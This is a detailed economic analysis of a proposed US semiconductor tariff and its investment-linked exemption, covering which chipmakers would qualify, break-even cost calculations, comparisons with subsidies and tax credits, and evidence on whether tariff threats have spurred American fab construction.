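Texas Instruments said in June 2025 that it would invest more than $60 billion in seven fabs in Texas and Utah. GlobalFoundries announced $16 billion the same month for its sites in New York and Vermont. Intel said in 2024 that it planned to invest more than $100 billion in the US, including in new fabs in Arizona and Ohio, but it has since postponed its first Ohio fab to 2030 or 2031. If the government copied the medicine rules and counted only investment made from January 2025 onward, some of this spending would be too early to qualify.

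How the tariff treats packaging may matter more for Intel and Texas Instruments than the size of the allowance. Both companies send many of the wafers they make in the United States to plants in Asia for packaging and then bring the finished chips back. So a company that makes nearly all its chips in American fabs could still owe duty on them, unless Commerce decided to go by where the wafer was made.

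It can be hard to separate American companies from foreign ones. GlobalFoundries, for example, has its headquarters in New York State, but its largest shareholder is Mubadala, a state investment fund in Abu Dhabi. If the rules depended on nationality, Commerce would have to decide whether to go by a company's headquarters, its owners or the country where it is registered. A rule based on the location of the factory would be much simpler to apply.

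### Companies that own no fabs

Nvidia, AMD and Apple would earn no allowance under the Taiwan formula because they own no fabs, even though they sell many more advanced chips, or devices built around them, than most companies that do. To get an exemption, they would need a share of their supplier's allowance or special terms of their own.

Companies can avoid the tariff on some chips by ordering them from American fabs. TSMC already makes Nvidia's Blackwell chips in Arizona, The Straits Times reported. This works fully only if the chips are also packaged and assembled in the US, so TSMC's planned packaging plants in Arizona would help Nvidia even if they earned TSMC no allowance.

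Under rules like those for medicines, Nvidia could count the Blackwell chips that TSMC makes for it in Arizona. But TSMC might want to count the same wafers toward its own allowance. Commerce would have to choose between them or divide the credit to avoid granting relief twice for the same wafer.

Some companies might also negotiate special terms. Trump announced his original exemption at an event with Apple, which had just raised its planned American spending to $600 billion over four years, and he did not indicate that Apple would need a fab to qualify. Lutnick signed agreements with individual drug companies before the tariff on medicines began. Large companies could probably get similar deals for chips, but their tariff relief would then depend on how well they got along with the administration.

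Much of what technology companies spend in the United States goes to things other than chip production. In April 2025, Nvidia said it and its partners would produce up to $500 billion of AI infrastructure in the country within four years. That figure is the value of the goods, not the cost of the factories, and much of the work is server assembly. The tariff offset that Lutnick recommended in January covers chip production and certain parts of its supply chain. A server plant uses chips but does not help make them, so it probably would not count unless Commerce defined the supply chain very broadly.

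American assembly could still reduce the duty, because the importer would bring in parts instead of a whole server. At a rate of 25% on its whole value, an imported $300,000 server with eight processor boards worth $30,000 each would incur a duty of $75,000. If a company imported only the boards and bought everything else in the United States, it would owe $60,000, a fifth less, without any exemption.

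The cloud companies have a similar problem on a larger scale. Amazon, Google and Microsoft buy many servers, and Amazon and Google also design some of their own chips. All three already spend heavily on American data centers. If that spending counted as investment in chipmaking, the largest buyers of AI chips would all qualify without anyone building another fab, which would defeat the purpose. They are more likely to get relief from TSMC's allowance, as in the plan the Financial Times reported in February, or from a new version of the current data-center exemption.

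Makers of laptops, phones and game consoles would have a harder time qualifying because they use chips from many suppliers. A console might contain an AMD processor made by TSMC, memory from Samsung and dozens of cheaper chips from companies with no American factory. Even if TSMC and Samsung both passed on allowances, the importer could owe duty on the other chips. It might also owe duty on the case, screen or power supply if the tariff applied to the whole device. A console maker doesn't make chips, so it can't solve this by building a fab.

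USTR's proposed Section 301 tariffs, which could reach 35% on consoles from Vietnam, exclude goods already subject to certain Section 232 tariffs. If the government extended that exclusion to all goods covered by phase two, a console maker might prefer a chip tariff of 15% or 25% to the Section 301 tariff it would otherwise owe.

Small electronics companies have the least influence over their suppliers. Limor Fried, who founded Adafruit Industries in New York, told AP News that chips were the most expensive part of Adafruit's products (*Trump's planned 100% computer chip tariff sparks confusion among businesses*, 2025). Adafruit buys them from American distributors and directly from companies in Taiwan and the Philippines. She said that with many tariffs, "we often have to wait until we get a bill to know our exposure". A company of that size could benefit from an allowance only if its distributor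 or chip supplier chose to share one.

### Smaller and Chinese chipmakers

Smaller chipmakers in Europe and Asia would probably struggle to qualify. Many make older, cheaper chips for cars, appliances and industrial machines, so they have gained much less than TSMC or SK hynix from AI demand. Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute for International Economics, a Washington think tank, told AP News that they "probably aren't large enough to get on the map for an exemption". He also doubted that they had enough spare capital to invest heavily in the United States.

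Chorzempa was talking about Trump's August 2025 plan, which had no published threshold. The Taiwan formula has no minimum size either, so a small fab could earn a small allowance. But even a small fab is a large investment for a company that makes older chips, which may sell for less than a dollar each. Some of these companies have been reducing their American production. The German chipmaker Infineon, a major supplier to carmakers, sold its Austin fab to an American company in 2025.

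These chips are cheap, but a car contains many of them. They open the windows, run the entertainment system and manage the battery. Chorzempa said a 100% chip tariff could raise prices by hundreds of dollars per vehicle if it applied to the chips inside. At the 15% ceiling promised to the European Union, the tariff would add about a seventh as much, so European makers would need an exemption less than makers in countries without a ceiling.

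A smaller company could also work with one that already has an American factory. The Taiwanese foundry UMC is developing a 12-nanometer process with Intel, and they expect mass production in 2027, according to udn. UMC would get American production without paying for a fab of its own, but it is unclear whether either company could claim an allowance. If the chips come from a factory Intel already has, Commerce might not count the capacity as new. If it did, the companies would have to agree on which of them would get the relief.

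Other Taiwanese companies supply chipmakers but do not make chips. GlobalWafers makes blank wafers and has a new plant in Texas that can produce about 300,000 a month. If the government counted blank wafers as chip capacity, the plant could earn a far larger allowance than most fabs. GlobalWafers sells no chips, so it would have little use for the allowance itself, but the allowance could be very valuable if the company were free to sell it. The Commerce Department would presumably count only wafers with finished circuits.

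Taiwan's government has set aside $800 million in a first round of financing for companies that want to invest in the United States, UDN reported. That could help a supplier or a packaging company, but it is less than 4% of the cost of the fab that TSMC is considering in Texas, so it will not enable many small companies to build advanced fabs of their own.

Chinese chipmakers are the least likely to get relief. None of the large ones has an American fab, and the administration treats their growth as a threat. They also face tariffs that an exemption from the Section 232 tariff would not remove. The United States already charges 50% on Chinese semiconductors under Section 301, according to Thompson Hine's *USTR issues affirmative determination in China semiconductor Section 301 investigation* (2026). USTR's *Notice of Action* (2025) added another tariff, which is zero until 23 June 2027, when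 it will rise to a rate that USTR has not yet announced.

Those duties apply to chips imported from China on their own, but not to Chinese chips inside other goods, such as a washing machine from Thailand. If phase two taxed the chips inside imported goods, many Chinese chips would be subject to US chip duties for the first time. Importers would have to pay, and no Chinese supplier would have an allowance to offer them.

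Foreign companies with fabs in China are a more difficult case. Solidigm makes NAND in Dalian, and Samsung has a large NAND factory in Xi'an. If either company earned an allowance in the United States, the government would have to decide whether the allowance could cover chips made in China. Allowing that would conflict with Washington's efforts to limit advanced chipmaking there. Even if the government did allow it, any of those chips shipped directly from China would still face the 50% duty.

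### Likely treatment by type of company

The table assumes that Washington uses something close to the Taiwan formula for other countries too, which it has not announced.

| Type of company | Likely treatment | What would decide it |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign foundry with American fabs (TSMC) | A large duty-free allowance | How many of its planned fabs count as new capacity |
| Foreign memory maker with an American foundry (Samsung) | Relief, but perhaps not for memory | Whether one type of chip can earn an allowance for another |
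| Foreign memory maker with only a packaging plant (SK hynix) | Partial relief or none | Whether packaging counts, and at what discount |
| American chipmakers with fabs abroad (Micron, Intel, Texas Instruments, GlobalFoundries) | At least the same terms as foreign makers | Whether existing fabs count, and how Commerce treats American wafers packaged abroad |
| Chip designers without fabs (Nvidia, AMD, Apple) | Relief through a supplier or an individual deal | Who may use a foundry's allowance |
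| Cloud companies (Amazon, Google, Microsoft) | Relief through a supplier or a data-center exemption | Whether January's exemption continues |
| Makers of laptops, phones and consoles | Little relief of their own | Whether the tariff applies to the whole device or only its chips |
| Smaller European and Asian chipmakers | The full tariff, up to any ceiling for their country | Whether a small investment or a partnership counts |
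| Chinese chipmakers | No relief | Whether the rules exclude them by nationality or only because they have no American fabs |

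## Would the exemption make it pay to build in the United States?

For advanced processors, a duty-free allowance would probably be worth the extra cost of making chips in the United States, because the formula agreed with Taiwan could save a company more than most estimates of that cost. For memory and older chips, the evidence is too thin to tell. The savings last only as long as the tariff does, and a company could collect some of them before its plant made any chips.

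### The break-even test

Let t be the tariff that a company would otherwise pay and g the extra cost of a US-made chip, both as shares of what the chip costs abroad. If the foreign cost is 1, an imported chip costs 1 + t and an American one costs 1 + g. A plain tariff, with no exemptions, therefore makes American production worthwhile when

g < t

Once a plant is finished, the Taiwan formula lets its owner import 1.5 chips duty-free for every chip the plant can make. Each American chip then saves t on itself and another 1.5t on imports, so the test becomes

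g < 2.5t

A 15% tariff on a $100 chip is $15. A company that makes one chip in America saves $15 on that chip and $22.50 on the 1.5 chips it imports tariff-free, or $37.50 in all. The American chip is worth making if it costs up to 37.5% more than a foreign one. At a 25% tariff, that limit rises to 62.5%.

A 15% ceiling for a country fixes t at 15%, however high the general rate is. A 300% tariff, the highest Trump threatened in December, would raise the break-even gap to 750% for a company with no ceiling but leave it at 37.5% for a European one. Taiwanese officials say Taiwan would get any lower rate another country negotiates, so if Washington gave one country 10%, the break-even gap for a Taiwanese company would fall to 25%.

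The allowance stops rewarding a company for building more once its American output reaches 40% of its US sales and all its imports are duty-free. Another American chip would only replace an untaxed import, and would cost the company g more than the import. An allowance can therefore bring less production to the United States than a plain tariff would. If American chips cost 10% more and the tariff is 15%, a plain tariff makes it cheaper to produce everything for the US market in America, but a company with an allowance would stop at 40%. If American chips cost 30% more, a plain tariff would bring no production, while the allowance would still bring 40% of the company's US sales.

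### What happens when the assumptions fail

The test assumes that the company itself bears the tariff. TSMC's customers, or the assemblers they hire, usually do the importing, so TSMC would gain only what it could charge them for the exemption. If it captured half the exemption's value, the break-even gap at a 15% tariff would fall from 37.5% to 18.75%. Customers can't easily avoid the tariff by switching to another foundry. TSMC's chairman, C.C. Wei, said on the *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026) that adopting another foundry's technology takes about five years. During that time TSMC could let its customers pay the tariff, so it would have less reason to seek the exemption unless it could charge them for it.

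This also assumes that the company sells at least 2.5 times its American capacity in the United States. If it sells less, it can't use the whole allowance. With US sales of 1.5 times capacity, it can use the allowance for only half a chip per American chip, and the break-even gap at a 15% tariff drops to 22.5%. If its American plant covers all its US sales, the plain-tariff test applies.

The extra cost g also has to include the cost of capital, which is the return investors expect on their money. Accounting figures usually leave it out. Suppose a fab for 30,000 wafers a month costs $20 billion to build in Taiwan and $32 billion in Arizona, and lasts ten years. If a wafer costs $10,000 to make in Taiwan, a year's output costs $3.6 billion there. Spread over ten years, the additional $12 billion adds $1.2 billion a year, a gap of 33%, and the plant looks worthwhile at a 15% tariff. But on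 average over those ten years, half of the $12 billion is not yet recovered, and a 10% return on that $6 billion adds $600 million a year. The gap is then 50%, and the plant is worthwhile at a 25% tariff but not at 15%.

A fourth complication favors the plant. Customs officers charge the duty on the price, while the simple test treats it as a share of production cost. TSMC's gross margin, the share of revenue left after production costs, was 66.4% in the third quarter, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's Q3 net profit hits new quarterly high* (2026). Production costs are therefore about a third of its prices, so a wafer that costs $10,000 to make would sell for about $30,000. A 15% tariff on it would be $4,500, or 45% of the production cost.

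The table shows how much more an American chip could cost to make before production in the United States stopped paying.

| Tariff | Plain tariff | With the 1.5 multiple | With the multiple, if production cost is a third of the price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 15% | 37.5% | 112.5% |
| 25% | 25% | 62.5% | 187.5% |
| 100% | 100% | 250% | 750% |

### How much more American chips cost

In July 2025, AMD's chief executive, Lisa Su, said chips from TSMC's Arizona plant would cost "more than 5% but less than 20%" more than similar ones from Taiwan, according to Bloomberg's *AMD CEO Says Chips From TSMC’s US Plant Cost 5% to 20%* (2025). That range compares the prices AMD pays, so it leaves out any extra cost that TSMC absorbs. Tom's Hardware's *AMD CEO says U.S.-made TSMC chips are more expensive, but worth it* reported that Su thought a more resilient supply chain was worth the money. The more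 customers will pay for American chips anyway, the less help TSMC needs from a tariff.

TechInsights, a research firm that models chip costs, also found a small cost gap. Its vice chair, Dan Hutcheson, said that processing a wafer costs TSMC less than 10% more in Arizona than in Taiwan, Flaherty reported. American wages are about three times as high, but labor makes up less than 2% of the cost in a highly automated fab, and the machines cost the same in both places, according to Tom's Hardware's *Producing wafers at TSMC Arizona is only 10% more expensive*.

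Other estimates are much higher. Industry sources expected a 30% markup on Arizona chips in 2025, according to Wccftech's *TSMC’s US Arizona Plant Could Hike Chip Prices*. The research firm SemiAnalysis put the cost of a comparable wafer at $16,123 in the United States, 141% more than the $6,681 in Taiwan, according to Silicon Wire's *TSMC Arizona Turns Profitable*. Silicon Wire is a minor site, so the exact figures deserve some caution. Wccftech also reports that SemiAnalysis's data show a large gap, and attributes it mainly to labor and depreciation, the share of the plant's cost counted each year. The claim about labor is hard to reconcile with TechInsights's analysis.

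TSMC's own figures allow a more recent check. In October 2026 its finance chief, Wendell Huang, said that new overseas fabs would lower the company's gross margin by nearly 2 percentage points in 2026, and by 3 to 4 points in the next several years as more American fabs start up, according to a transcript on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn. The implied cost gap depends on how much of TSMC's revenue comes from those fabs. More than 90% of its capacity is in Taiwan, according to *TSMC Overseas Fabs* (Patel, Lee and Koch, 2025). If the overseas fabs account for a tenth of revenue, a 2-point drop for the whole company means that their margin is about 20 points lower than in Taiwan. Production would then take up about 52% of the price overseas and 32% in Taiwan, making it roughly 60% more expensive overseas.

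This estimate is rough because the overseas fabs include a plant in Japan and a new fab is expensive to run until it fills up. If the fabs bring in a fifth of revenue, the gap is about 30%. But a gap of 10% on a tenth of revenue would lower TSMC's margin by only about 0.3 points, so TechInsights' figure cannot describe TSMC's costs during the start-up years. It may be closer to the cost of a mature American fab.

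Much of the disagreement comes from confusing the cost of building a fab with the cost of running one. Huang told CNBC in July that building a fab in the United States costs roughly four to five times as much as in Taiwan, according to TrendForce's *TSMC’s $265B U.S. Bet* (2026). If that figure covers the building but not the machines, the cost of the whole project rises by less. A $20 billion fab in Taiwan might consist of a $4 billion building and $16 billion in machines. At four times the price, the building would cost $16 billion in Arizona, bringing the total to $32 billion, or 60% more. The gap may narrow with experience. TechInsights' *TSMC'S True Cost* (2025) describes the high figures then circulating as a rule of thumb for a company's first fab at a new site with an inexperienced workforce.

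If the tariff lasted and TSMC could capture the value of the exemption, making advanced chips in America would pay on nearly all these estimates. Even at SemiAnalysis's estimate of 141%, a tariff of about 19% would be enough, because the duty applies to a price three times the production cost. TSMC's American fab already makes money without a broad tariff. TrendForce reported that it contributed NT$14.6 billion (about $460 million) to TSMC's income in the second quarter of 2026. The fab could still cost much more to run than a Taiwanese one and make a profit, because TSMC's prices are high enough to cover a large gap.

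No comparable estimate of g seems to exist for memory. Korean chipmakers argue that their costs depend on very large clusters, which suggests that g is higher for memory than for processors, at least for the first American fab. At today's prices, the tariff would also be larger relative to production cost for memory. Wei joked in July that he was jealous of a memory company's 86% gross margin. At that margin, production cost is 14% of the price, so a 15% tariff would exceed the cost of making the chip. But that margin comes from a shortage. In a glut, memory prices can fall close to production cost, and the break-even gap with a 15% tariff would drop back toward 37.5%. A memory fab started now would have to last through several cycles of shortage and glut.

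The case for building in the United States is weakest for older chips. TSMC opened a joint venture called WaferTech in Washington State in the 1990s. Patel and colleagues wrote that the venture took four years to get operations under control, and that profit margins on identical products stayed 20–25% below those in Taiwan. Many older chips now come from foreign fabs that have already paid for themselves. A company that owns one would compare the full cost of a new American plant with only the running cost of its existing one. If the plant and machines account for half of a chip's full cost, the American chip would cost twice as much to make, even with identical wages and power prices. TSMC and the Korean memory makers, by contrast, need new fabs anyway and only have to decide where to build them.

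### Relief before the first chip

While a company is building a US plant, the Taiwan formula lets it import chips equal to 2.5 times the plant's planned capacity without tariffs. This gives the company a reason to build slowly, because it gets the exemption before it has to pay the higher cost of American production.

The same hypothetical fab would make $3.6 billion worth of wafers a year. If, for simplicity, the duty applies to production cost, the allowance saves the company $1.35 billion a year during construction at a 15% tariff. The tariff savings stay the same after the fab opens, but if American wafers cost 20% more, the top of Su's range, the company also pays $720 million a year in extra production costs. Each year the company delays opening the fab therefore saves it $720 million, plus whatever it gains by spending the construction money later.

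A company that is short of chips has a much better reason to hurry. At TSMC's margins, the fab's output would bring in about $6.5 billion a year in gross profit, nine times what a year's delay would save. Wei called the gap between demand and supply "very big" in July, and said TSMC was moving as fast as it could. A company with spare capacity in Asia, or any company in a slump, would be more tempted to wait.

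The formula also encourages a company to plan a larger fab than it needs. Doubling the planned capacity would double the savings to $2.7 billion a year, as long as the company had enough US sales to use the allowance. The larger plan would cost the company little until it had to build the second half.

TSMC's July expansion shows that a real investment plan can lack a firm timetable. The Commerce Department credited the trade deal with Taiwan for the additional $100 billion, but when analysts asked whether TSMC would spend it over three or five years, Wei said the schedule would depend on the market and customers' demand (Focus Taiwan, 2026). This is ordinary business caution, but Commerce would find it hard to turn such a plan into an annual allowance.

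Wei has a similar problem with his own customers. He said he believes each of their forecasts, but "all the truth together is not a truth", so TSMC checks whether the data centers that will use its chips are being built. Commerce would need to check on chipmakers' fabs in much the same way.

The main argument for early relief is that a new fab takes years to start producing chips. TSMC says it takes more than five years to develop a technology, prepare the capacity and reach high-volume production. Without early relief, the company in the example would pay $5.4 billion in duty over four years of construction, or a sixth of the cost of its fab. American buyers would also pay more and have no new American chips to switch to, as industry analyst Jack Gold told Manufacturing Dive in January.

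This is a good argument for giving relief early, but not for basing it on planned capacity. The government could release the allowance in steps, as the company finishes the building, installs machines and runs its first wafers. A company that stalled would then stop earning more. But some delays are not the company's fault, and officials would often struggle to tell these from deliberate ones. Permits take about twice as long in the United States as in Taiwan, according to Patel and colleagues. Huang has also complained of "physical constraints" such as too few construction workers (Ma, 2026, *US plan for broader chip tariffs would deepen protectionism*, in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times).

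### A tariff that may not last as long as the plant

A fab started in early 2027 and built in four years would open in 2031, two years after Trump leaves office. The company could therefore count on tariff relief under this administration only during construction. If the next president dropped the tariff, the company would have a more expensive plant and no further savings.

The break-even test assumes that the tariff lasts as long as the plant. If the plant runs for 20 years and the tariff ends after five, the average break-even gap at a 15% tariff is a quarter of 37.5%, or about 9%. Money saved early is worth more, so a 10% discount rate raises the gap to about 17%. That is within Su's range of 5% to 20%, so it would no longer be clear that the plant was worthwhile. TSMC's large margins would raise the break-even gap again, but a maker of cheaper chips could not rely on that increase.

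Companies have reason to doubt that a tariff will last. The Supreme Court struck down Trump's emergency tariffs in February, and their replacements expired after 150 days, according to News India Times' *Trump proposes new tariffs on China, Europe, India and other trade partners* (2026). Senator Ron Wyden, who will lead the Senate Finance Committee when Democrats take control in January, promised to "use every tool at my disposal" to end what he called Trump's tariff chaos, according to Marketplace's *White House announces new tariffs on China, EU, and more* (2026). But Trump can veto a repeal, and some Democrats support tariffs on China, so Congress is unlikely to end a chip tariff before 2029.

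A tariff can also stay in place after the president who imposed it leaves office. President Joe Biden kept the tariffs on Chinese goods that Trump introduced in 2018, and importers still pay them. A chip tariff might last too, since both parties want more chipmaking in the United States. But a company would still have to invest billions of dollars without knowing what future presidents will do. Gold said that this kind of uncertainty makes it hard to write a business plan and "slows investment".

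Uncertainty about whether the tariff will last makes the early allowance riskier for the government. A company could announce a fab, import chips duty-free while it prepared the site, and wait until 2029 to see whether the tariff was still in place before buying the machines, which are the most expensive part.

### Who gains when only some sellers are exempt

An exemption may not lower chip prices for American buyers. Suppose they need 100 million chips a year, the world price is $100, and the tariff is 25%. Exempt companies can supply only 60 million, so the other 40 million come from companies that owe the tariff. Those companies won't sell for less than $125, so the exempt companies can charge $125 too.

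Buyers then pay $2.5 billion more than before. The government collects $1 billion of that as duty on the taxed chips. The exempt companies get the other $1.5 billion, from which they have to cover the extra cost of their American plants. If the exempt companies could supply all 100 million chips and competed with each other, the price would fall back toward $100 and buyers would get most of the benefit. An exemption is therefore worth more to a company when its rivals don't have one.

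Large buyers might do better than this through long-term contracts. Wei said in October that TSMC already prices wafers differently depending on where it makes them, according to *台積Q3法說／估全年營收成長44% 魏哲家曝晶圓定價* from the Taiwanese broadcaster 三立新聞網. A customer with enough bargaining power could ask for part of the tariff savings when agreeing to pay more for Arizona wafers.

Economists have studied a closely related policy, the domestic-content rule, which requires a manufacturer to use a certain share of local parts or pay a penalty. In *The Theory of Domestic Content Protection and Content Preference*, Grossman (1981) showed that such a rule is equivalent to a combination of more familiar trade policies, and that the manufacturers' technology determines how strongly each one applies.

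The chip allowance similarly combines a tariff of t on imports with a subsidy of 1.5t for each chip made in America, which the government pays by giving up duty. At a 15% tariff, the subsidy is worth 22.5% of an imported chip's value. But a company gets it only if it has imports to exempt. A new American chipmaker with one fab in Ohio and none abroad would get nothing from its allowance unless it could sell it, while a foreign rival with an identical fab would get the full amount. This difference could well be one of the "anomalous and undesirable outcomes" that Grossman warned content rules could produce.

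Content rules can even hurt domestic suppliers. *Content Protection and Oligopolistic Interactions* (Krishna and Itoh, 1986) shows this for a market with one domestic and one foreign supplier of parts, where the rule gives the foreign supplier a reason to match the domestic one's price increases and cuts. The memory market also has only a few large sellers, so Micron would not necessarily gain from a rule that tied Samsung's and SK hynix's imports to American production. The comparison is loose, though, because a content rule applies to the companies that buy parts, while the chip allowance applies to the companies that make them.

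### The comparison with subsidies and tax credits

The government could also subsidize American production directly. With a subsidy of s for each chip, as a share of the foreign cost, American production would be worthwhile when g < s, even without a tariff. Chip prices would not rise. Taxpayers would bear the cost instead of data centers and laptop makers, and it would appear in the federal budget.

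For the example fab, with $3.6 billion of output and a 20% cost gap, a subsidy of $720 million a year would cover the gap. A 25% tariff with the 1.5 multiple would be worth $2.25 billion a year to the same company, more than three times what it needs. A direct subsidy can match the gap more closely, but only if officials know how large the gap is. Companies have reason to exaggerate it, and published estimates for advanced chips range from under 10% to 141%.

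Trump prefers tariffs to grants. "Chip companies don't need money," he said of the $6.6 billion grant that the Biden administration gave TSMC (Wullman, *Trump threatens 100% import tariffs on global microchip leader TSMC*). He has also said that he got TSMC to expand its American plans by threatening it with a 100% tariff (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025, *The Biden administration gave TSMC billions to build its semiconductors*). He has a point about the money, since a company with a 66% gross margin can afford to build a fab without a grant. But it may still prefer to build the fab in Taiwan. A threat also costs the government nothing if it works, whereas a grant uses public money even when the company would have built the fab anyway. An exemption has the same flaw as a grant, because it also goes to companies that were going to build regardless.

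The United States already has a tax credit for chip factories. In 2025 Congress raised it from 25% to 35% of the investment, for projects that start construction by the end of 2026. At 35%, the credit alone could cut the cost of the $32 billion Arizona fab by up to $11.2 billion, to $20.8 billion. That is almost the same as the cost in Taiwan, although Taiwan and South Korea offer chipmakers tax breaks of their own. The credit also avoids the problem of inflated plans, because a company earns it on money it has spent on a plant that goes into service.

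Direct support is usually safer for an investor than a tariff, since a company receives most of it within a few years and does not need a future president to keep the policy. But it still carries some risk. In August 2025 the Trump administration took shares in Intel in exchange for grants that the Biden administration had already awarded without requiring a stake.

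## Has tariff pressure brought chip factories to the United States so far?

Chipmakers have pledged hundreds of billions of dollars for American factories since Trump began threatening chip tariffs, but no major fab announced in that time appears to be making chips yet. The large fabs that have recently opened or will open soon come from plans made before the threats. Tariff pressure probably enlarged some of the newer pledges, especially TSMC's, but it is hard to tell by how much because subsidies, a tax credit and demand for AI chips encouraged the same investments.

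### Pledges before and after the threats

At TSMC's Arizona site in December, Trump credited his tariffs for the company's decision to "build here", The Straits Times reported. In October he claimed $22.2 trillion in investment commitments across the economy, according to Sentinel Assam's *US President Donald Trump unveils Major US Chip Investments*. Such totals give little information about chip investment, and Bloomberg Economics found that many of the White House's investment figures were inflated or lacked key details.

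The Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA), which represents American chip companies, publishes a narrower total of announced private investment in chips. The total was nearly $450 billion in May 2024, according to SIA's *New Report Projects Positive Impact of CHIPS Act, but Challenges Remain*. Converge Digest's *U.S. Semi Industry Sets Sights on $701B Market with Historic Reinvestments* reported that it passed $500 billion in 2025. By August 2026 it was more than $770 billion since 2020, across 160 projects, according to LaRocca's *Chips see historic growth amid intensifying global competition* (2026).

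Companies had therefore announced almost 60% of the current total before Trump won the 2024 election, and they have announced about $320 billion since. TSMC raised its planned investment by $200 billion in that time, so it may account for most of the increase.

Trump argued for chip tariffs late in his 2024 campaign and threatened them as president on 27 January 2025. The table lists the main pledges alongside the main policies.

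| Date | Event | Type |
|---|---|---|
| January 2022 | Intel announces two fabs in Ohio for more than $20 billion | Pledge |
| August 2022 | Biden signs the CHIPS Act, with $39 billion in manufacturing incentives and a 25% tax credit | Subsidy and tax credit |
| October 2022 | Micron plans up to $100 billion in New York over 20 years | Pledge |
| December 2022 | TSMC raises its Arizona plan from $12 billion to $40 billion | Pledge |
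| April 2024 | TSMC raises its plan to $65 billion; SK hynix announces its Indiana plant | Pledge |
| November 2024 | Commerce completes the first major CHIPS Act awards | Subsidy |
| January 2025 | Trump threatens tariffs on foreign chips | Tariff threat |
| March 2025 | TSMC raises its plan to $165 billion | Pledge |
| April 2025 | Commerce opens the Section 232 investigation of chips | Tariff threat |
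| June 2025 | Texas Instruments announces more than $60 billion; Micron raises its plan to about $200 billion | Pledge |
| July 2025 | Congress raises the tax credit to 35% | Tax credit |
| August 2025 | Trump announces a 100% chip tariff but does not impose it | Tariff threat |
| January 2026 | The narrow chip tariff begins; Taiwan agrees to $250 billion of investment | Tariff and trade deal |
| July 2026 | TSMC raises its plan to $265 billion; Micron raises its plan to about $250 billion | Pledge |

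TSMC announced its first Arizona fab in May 2020, more than two years before Biden signed the CHIPS Act, although The Straits Times credits that law with spurring the project. Trump was president at the time, and his officials had urged the company to come to the United States, but he had not yet threatened tariffs on Taiwanese chips.

The best evidence for Trump's account is TSMC's March 2025 pledge, which its chairman, C.C. Wei, announced at the White House five weeks after the tariff threat. It was larger than all the company's earlier American plans combined. AP reported that Wei joked in December that "every time you meet with POTUS, you need to add $100 billion". A company facing a tariff has more reason to announce a large number than to commit to a date, and AP called even the $265 billion "aspirational" because TSMC has no timeline for reaching it.

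Some of the other pledges contain less new money than they seem to. Texas Instruments was already building some of the seven fabs in its $60 billion plan. After the Taiwan deal, Lutnick spoke of a "$500 billion down payment", according to Mint's *Taiwan rejects US's 40% chip supply relocation goal, calls it 'impossible'*. That figure combined $250 billion in promised investment with $250 billion in credit guarantees. The investment included money that TSMC had pledged the year before, and the guarantees help companies borrow but do not themselves pay for factories.

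In September, Lutnick said Taiwan would soon announce another $20 billion to $30 billion in investments as part of the same agreement, according to Taipei Times' *Taiwan to announce at least US$20bn in US chip investments* (2026). If that money is part of the $250 billion, adding it to the total would count it twice.

### From pledges to chips

Spending on factory construction rose before the tariff threats and has fallen since. The annual rate across all industries averaged $81.9 billion in 2021 and $235.6 billion in 2024, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Total Construction Spending* (2026). It fell to $223.7 billion by the second quarter of 2025, the Bureau reported, and to $172.7 billion by June 2026. Spending fell again in October, according to Obando's *Construction spending spiked on data centers in October, fell for manufacturing* (2026).

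Those figures include car, battery and medicine plants, but chip factories drove much of the boom. Plants for computers, electronics and electrical goods made up 72% of the growth between August 2021 and August 2024, according to the data-graphics site Voronoi. Spending on these plants peaked in July 2024 and fell 8.4% over the next year, to an annual rate of $115 billion (Voronoi, 2025). In January 2026 a builders' association still blamed this category for the wider decline, according to Construction Owners' *Construction spending stalls despite data center growth*.

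FMI, a construction consultancy, expects factory construction to fall 17.4% in 2026. It says the chip and battery plants begun between 2022 and 2024 are past their most expensive building phase and few new projects are replacing them (New York Construction Report, *U.S. construction spending projected to slip 1.3% in 2026*, 2026).

Companies may still be following through on their newer pledges despite the decline. TSMC broke ground on its latest phase only in December, and the construction figures largely leave out chipmaking machines, so a company fitting out a finished building could be spending heavily while its construction spending falls. But the figures show that the building boom peaked six months before Trump took office, so the tariffs did not start it.

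Capacity changes even more slowly. The United States had 37% of the world's fab capacity in 1990, 12% in 2020 and 10% in 2022, according to SIA. *Strengthening the U.S. Semiconductor Manufacturing Workforce* (Karsten and Koslosky, 2026) gives a share of 12% for 2023, but it uses a different source, so the difference from SIA's 2022 figure does not show a recovery. Neither figure includes most of the fabs now under construction, and no newer official figure seems to exist.

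In a May 2024 report, SIA projected that US chipmaking capacity would triple between 2022 and 2032. The US share of world capacity would rise only from 10% to about 14%, because capacity elsewhere would roughly double. SIA expected the US share to fall to 8% without new support for investment.

The same research projected an American share of 28% by 2032 for advanced processors and other logic chips made with technology below 10 nanometers, according to SIA's *Semiconductors Power the Modern World*. The Biden administration had set a 2030 goal of about 20% of the most advanced logic chips. Both figures predate the tariff threats, so they offer a rough baseline. Reaching 28% in 2032 would only match what SIA expected without a chip tariff.

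TSMC's only working fab in Arizona started volume production before Trump returned to office. TSMC announced the next one in 2022, and it is due in 2027.

American companies took 53.4% of the world's chip sales in 2025, LaRocca reports, but that figure includes chips made abroad, such as Nvidia processors made in Taiwan. Trump predicted in October that the country would have "close to 50 per cent of the chip business". He presumably meant production, where the US share is far below 50%, since American companies already have more than half of sales.

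### Why the cause is hard to isolate

Demand alone could explain a large expansion. World chip sales reached a record $795.6 billion in 2025, and LaRocca cites an industry forecast of $1.5 trillion for 2026. TSMC attributes its added American capacity to strong demand from American customers, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Marks TSMC's Fifth Arizona Expansion Phase* (2026). Some of those customers also want chips from outside Taiwan in case of a war or an earthquake, and will pay more for them.

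The CHIPS Act gave companies another reason to build. Its largest funding round had drawn 692 statements of interest and 92 full applications by June 2024 (Erten, Stiglitz and Verhoogen, 2025, *Employment Impacts of the CHIPS Act*). By the end of January 2025, the Commerce Department had awarded $30.7 billion in grants from that round. The largest grant was $7.9 billion for Intel. The department pays out each grant as the company reaches agreed milestones.

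The tax credit may matter more for recent decisions, because companies can claim it without a grant if they begin construction by the end of 2026. That deadline gives them a strong reason to break ground in 2026, and several did or planned to, including TSMC and Samsung. By contrast, the broad chip tariff still has no start date. The equipment makers' association SEMI (2026) said in August that the credit's "looming" expiration was adding uncertainty for its members, and welcomed support for the credit from senior senators of both parties.

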